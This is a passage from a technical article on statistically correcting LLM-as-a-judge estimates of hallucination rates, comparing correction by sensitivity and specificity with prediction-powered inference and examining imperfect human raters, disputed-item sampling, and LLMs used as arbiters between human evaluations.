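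The correction also becomes unstable if the grader is barely better than guessing. With a sensitivity and specificity of 55%, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one point in the flag rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this problem. If a grader flags nothing, the correction has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents that handle transactions, which flagged nothing in one batch even though its recall, counted by type of fault, was about 20%. The paper concludes that, without human data, a rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate.

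Researchers can reuse the estimates of sensitivity and specificity for a new model only if the grader behaves the same way on that model's answers. If the new model's errors are subtler and the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, correcting with the old estimates would give an error rate of 7.8% when the true rate is 12.5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

The second method, prediction-powered inference, skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures how much the grader overcounts or undercounts on a random human-labelled sample, and subtracts that from the grader's overall rate:

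$$\text{estimate} = \text{grader's overall rate} - (\text{grader's rate in the sample} - \text{human rate in the sample})$$

Suppose the grader flags 20% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 400, the grader flags 76 (19%) and people flag 48 (12%). The grader overcounts by seven percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate of the hallucination rate is 20% − 7%, or 13%.

A poor grader doesn't bias this estimate, but its errors add noise, which can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. A refined version therefore adds only part of the one-point difference between the grader's two rates to the human rate of 12%. It adds a larger part when the grader tracks the human labels more closely.

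*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically and in simulations. The table applies the standard formulas to the earlier grader, which is right 90% of the time on each class. The example uses a true rate of 12.5%, 10,000 graded answers and human labels for 400 randomly chosen answers.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin of error |
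|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 20% | ±0.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 12.5% | ±3.2 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 12.5% | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 12.5% | ±3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, refined | 12.5% | ±2.5 points |

The grader's estimate alone looks precise but is far from the true rate. The refined method is about as precise as 690 human labels would be without a grader, a useful but modest saving. The correction by sensitivity and specificity does worse than the 400 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive a formula under which this grader would improve on human labels only if the true rate were between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the equivalent condition, although one did on an easier set of questions.

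That correction still has one advantage: the human-labelled set can have a different share of hallucinated answers. Suppose researchers calibrate the same grader on a set in which half of the answers are hallucinated. Its misses and false alarms cancel out, so it flags 50% of the answers, as people do. Prediction-powered inference therefore leaves the 20% estimate unchanged. Sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, so the correction based on them gives 12.5%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

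The choice therefore depends on where the human labels come from. Refined prediction-powered inference is the better method if they come from a fresh random sample of the answers under study. If they come from an older calibration set, only correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity can work, provided the grader hasn't become better or worse at spotting the errors.

### When the raters miss errors too

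Both methods assume the human labels are correct. That is a strong assumption for hallucinations, since even experts missed many of the errors planted in research reports.

Return to the sample of 400 answers in which people flagged 48 and the grader flagged 76. Suppose the raters found only 60% of the errors and raised no false alarms. There were then 80 hallucinated answers, and the full picture might be this:

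| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, raters found it | 43 | 5 | 48 |
| Hallucinated, raters missed it | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| Sound | 4 | 316 | 320 |
| Total | 76 | 324 | 400 |

The grader catches 72 of the 80 hallucinated answers, and 72 of its 76 flags (95%) are correct. But when its flags are compared with the raters' labels, 33 of the 76 count as false alarms.

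Prediction-powered inference gives 13%, as before. The other method, using a measured sensitivity of 43/48 and specificity of 319/352, also gives about 13%. With the grader's real sensitivity and specificity, a flag rate of 20% implies a true rate of about 21%. The uncorrected 20% was nearly right, and both corrections made the estimate much worse.

The agreement between the two methods doesn't show that their estimates are right, because both inherit the same mistake from the same labels. A larger human sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

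This grader would also do badly on the alternative annotator test. If three crowd workers had all given the labels above, each would score higher than the grader on 38 of the 400 items and lower on none. With the allowance of 0.1, the grader would not beat any of them, although it found 72 errors and they found 48.

Known-answer items can help here by measuring the raters' recall. If raters find 60% of planted errors and raise no false alarms, dividing 13% by 0.6 gives an estimated true rate of about 22%. But if their recall on natural errors could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the true rate could be between 19% and 26%.

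### Random items or disputed ones

Because human review is expensive, it can be reserved for items where two graders disagree, or where a grader disagrees with an existing label. These items contain more mistakes than random ones, so reviewing them is a good way to clean up a benchmark. It also shows which judge is right more often when the two differ. Reviewing a random sample instead shows how common hallucinations are and how many the grader misses.

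Using disputed items for the second purpose can give impossible results. Suppose grader A flags 20% of 10,000 answers, and a second grader disagrees with it on 1,000 of them. People review 400 of these disputed answers and flag 40% of them, while A had flagged 75%. If the researcher treats these 400 as a random sample, prediction-powered inference subtracts the 35-point difference from A's 20% and gives an estimated hallucination rate of −15%.

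The overcount of 35 points applies only to the disputed tenth of the answers, so it lowers the overall rate by 3.5 points, to 16.5%. That figure is still based on the assumption that the graders were right whenever they agreed. To check this, the researcher also needs a random sample of the undisputed answers. Suppose people review 200 of these, clear 10 that both graders had flagged, and flag 4 that both had passed. The graders overcounted by a net 6 in 200, or 3%, on nine tenths of the answers. Correcting for this lowers the overall rate by another 2.7 points, to about 13.8%.

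Like the FDA's approach to medical tests, this gives a valid estimate because the researcher knows what share of each group people reviewed. If reviewers pick whatever looks suspicious, the researcher can't weight the results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier human answers. Newer versions, including the paper's own method for ranking models, relax this assumption.

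The correction by sensitivity and specificity also works best with an uneven split of hallucinated and sound answers. If hallucinations are uncommon, most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms on the many sound answers. Lee and colleagues give a rule for choosing the split. For a grader that flags 20% of answers and errs equally often on both classes, it works out to about four sound answers for each hallucinated one. With 400 labels in the earlier example, this split gives a margin of error of 3.9 points, compared with 4.7 for an even split.

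### LLMs as arbiters between human evaluations

In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) looked at three published human evaluations of AI-written text. Two other teams had repeated each evaluation as exactly as possible. In each case, one team broadly confirmed the original result and the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz gave groups of LLMs the same instructions as the human raters and checked which team's result the LLMs' scores supported.

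The LLMs' scores mostly agreed with those of the original evaluation and the team that had confirmed it. For the informativeness of meeting summaries, the scores from nine groups of LLMs correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original scores and close to zero with the dissenting team's. The result was less clear for the grammar of basketball reports, where the LLMs' correlation with the dissenting team was weak but positive. Huidrom and Belz conclude that LLMs can serve as a check when several different ones agree strongly with each other and with one side, and disagree strongly with the other.

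The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they are based on average scores for only three to seven systems. In the meeting study, one of the seven "systems" was a set of human-written summaries, which nearly everyone scored far above the rest. Without those summaries, the published scores give correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.6 between the LLMs and the original evaluation. The nine groups of LLMs were also different combinations of the same six models, so they agreed with each other partly because they shared models.

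An LLM's vote also can't show why people disagreed. The dissenting team's scores for the coherence and repetition of the basketball reports correlated negatively with everyone else's. Huidrom and Belz suggest that a bug may have reversed the scores. But a reversal would have put the human-written reports last, and they came third on coherence and joint second on repetition. Almost all of the conflict was over one template-filling system, which the dissenting team ranked first and the others last. The dissenting raters may simply have liked its plain, regular style.

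None of these evaluations measured hallucinations, and using LLMs to settle disagreements between raters would be riskier there. Suppose one team of raters finds hallucinations in 12% of answers and another finds them in 20%. If the LLMs' ratings agree with the first team's, both may be right, or both may have missed the same errors. Giving both teams the same items, with the correct ratings already known, would be a better test.
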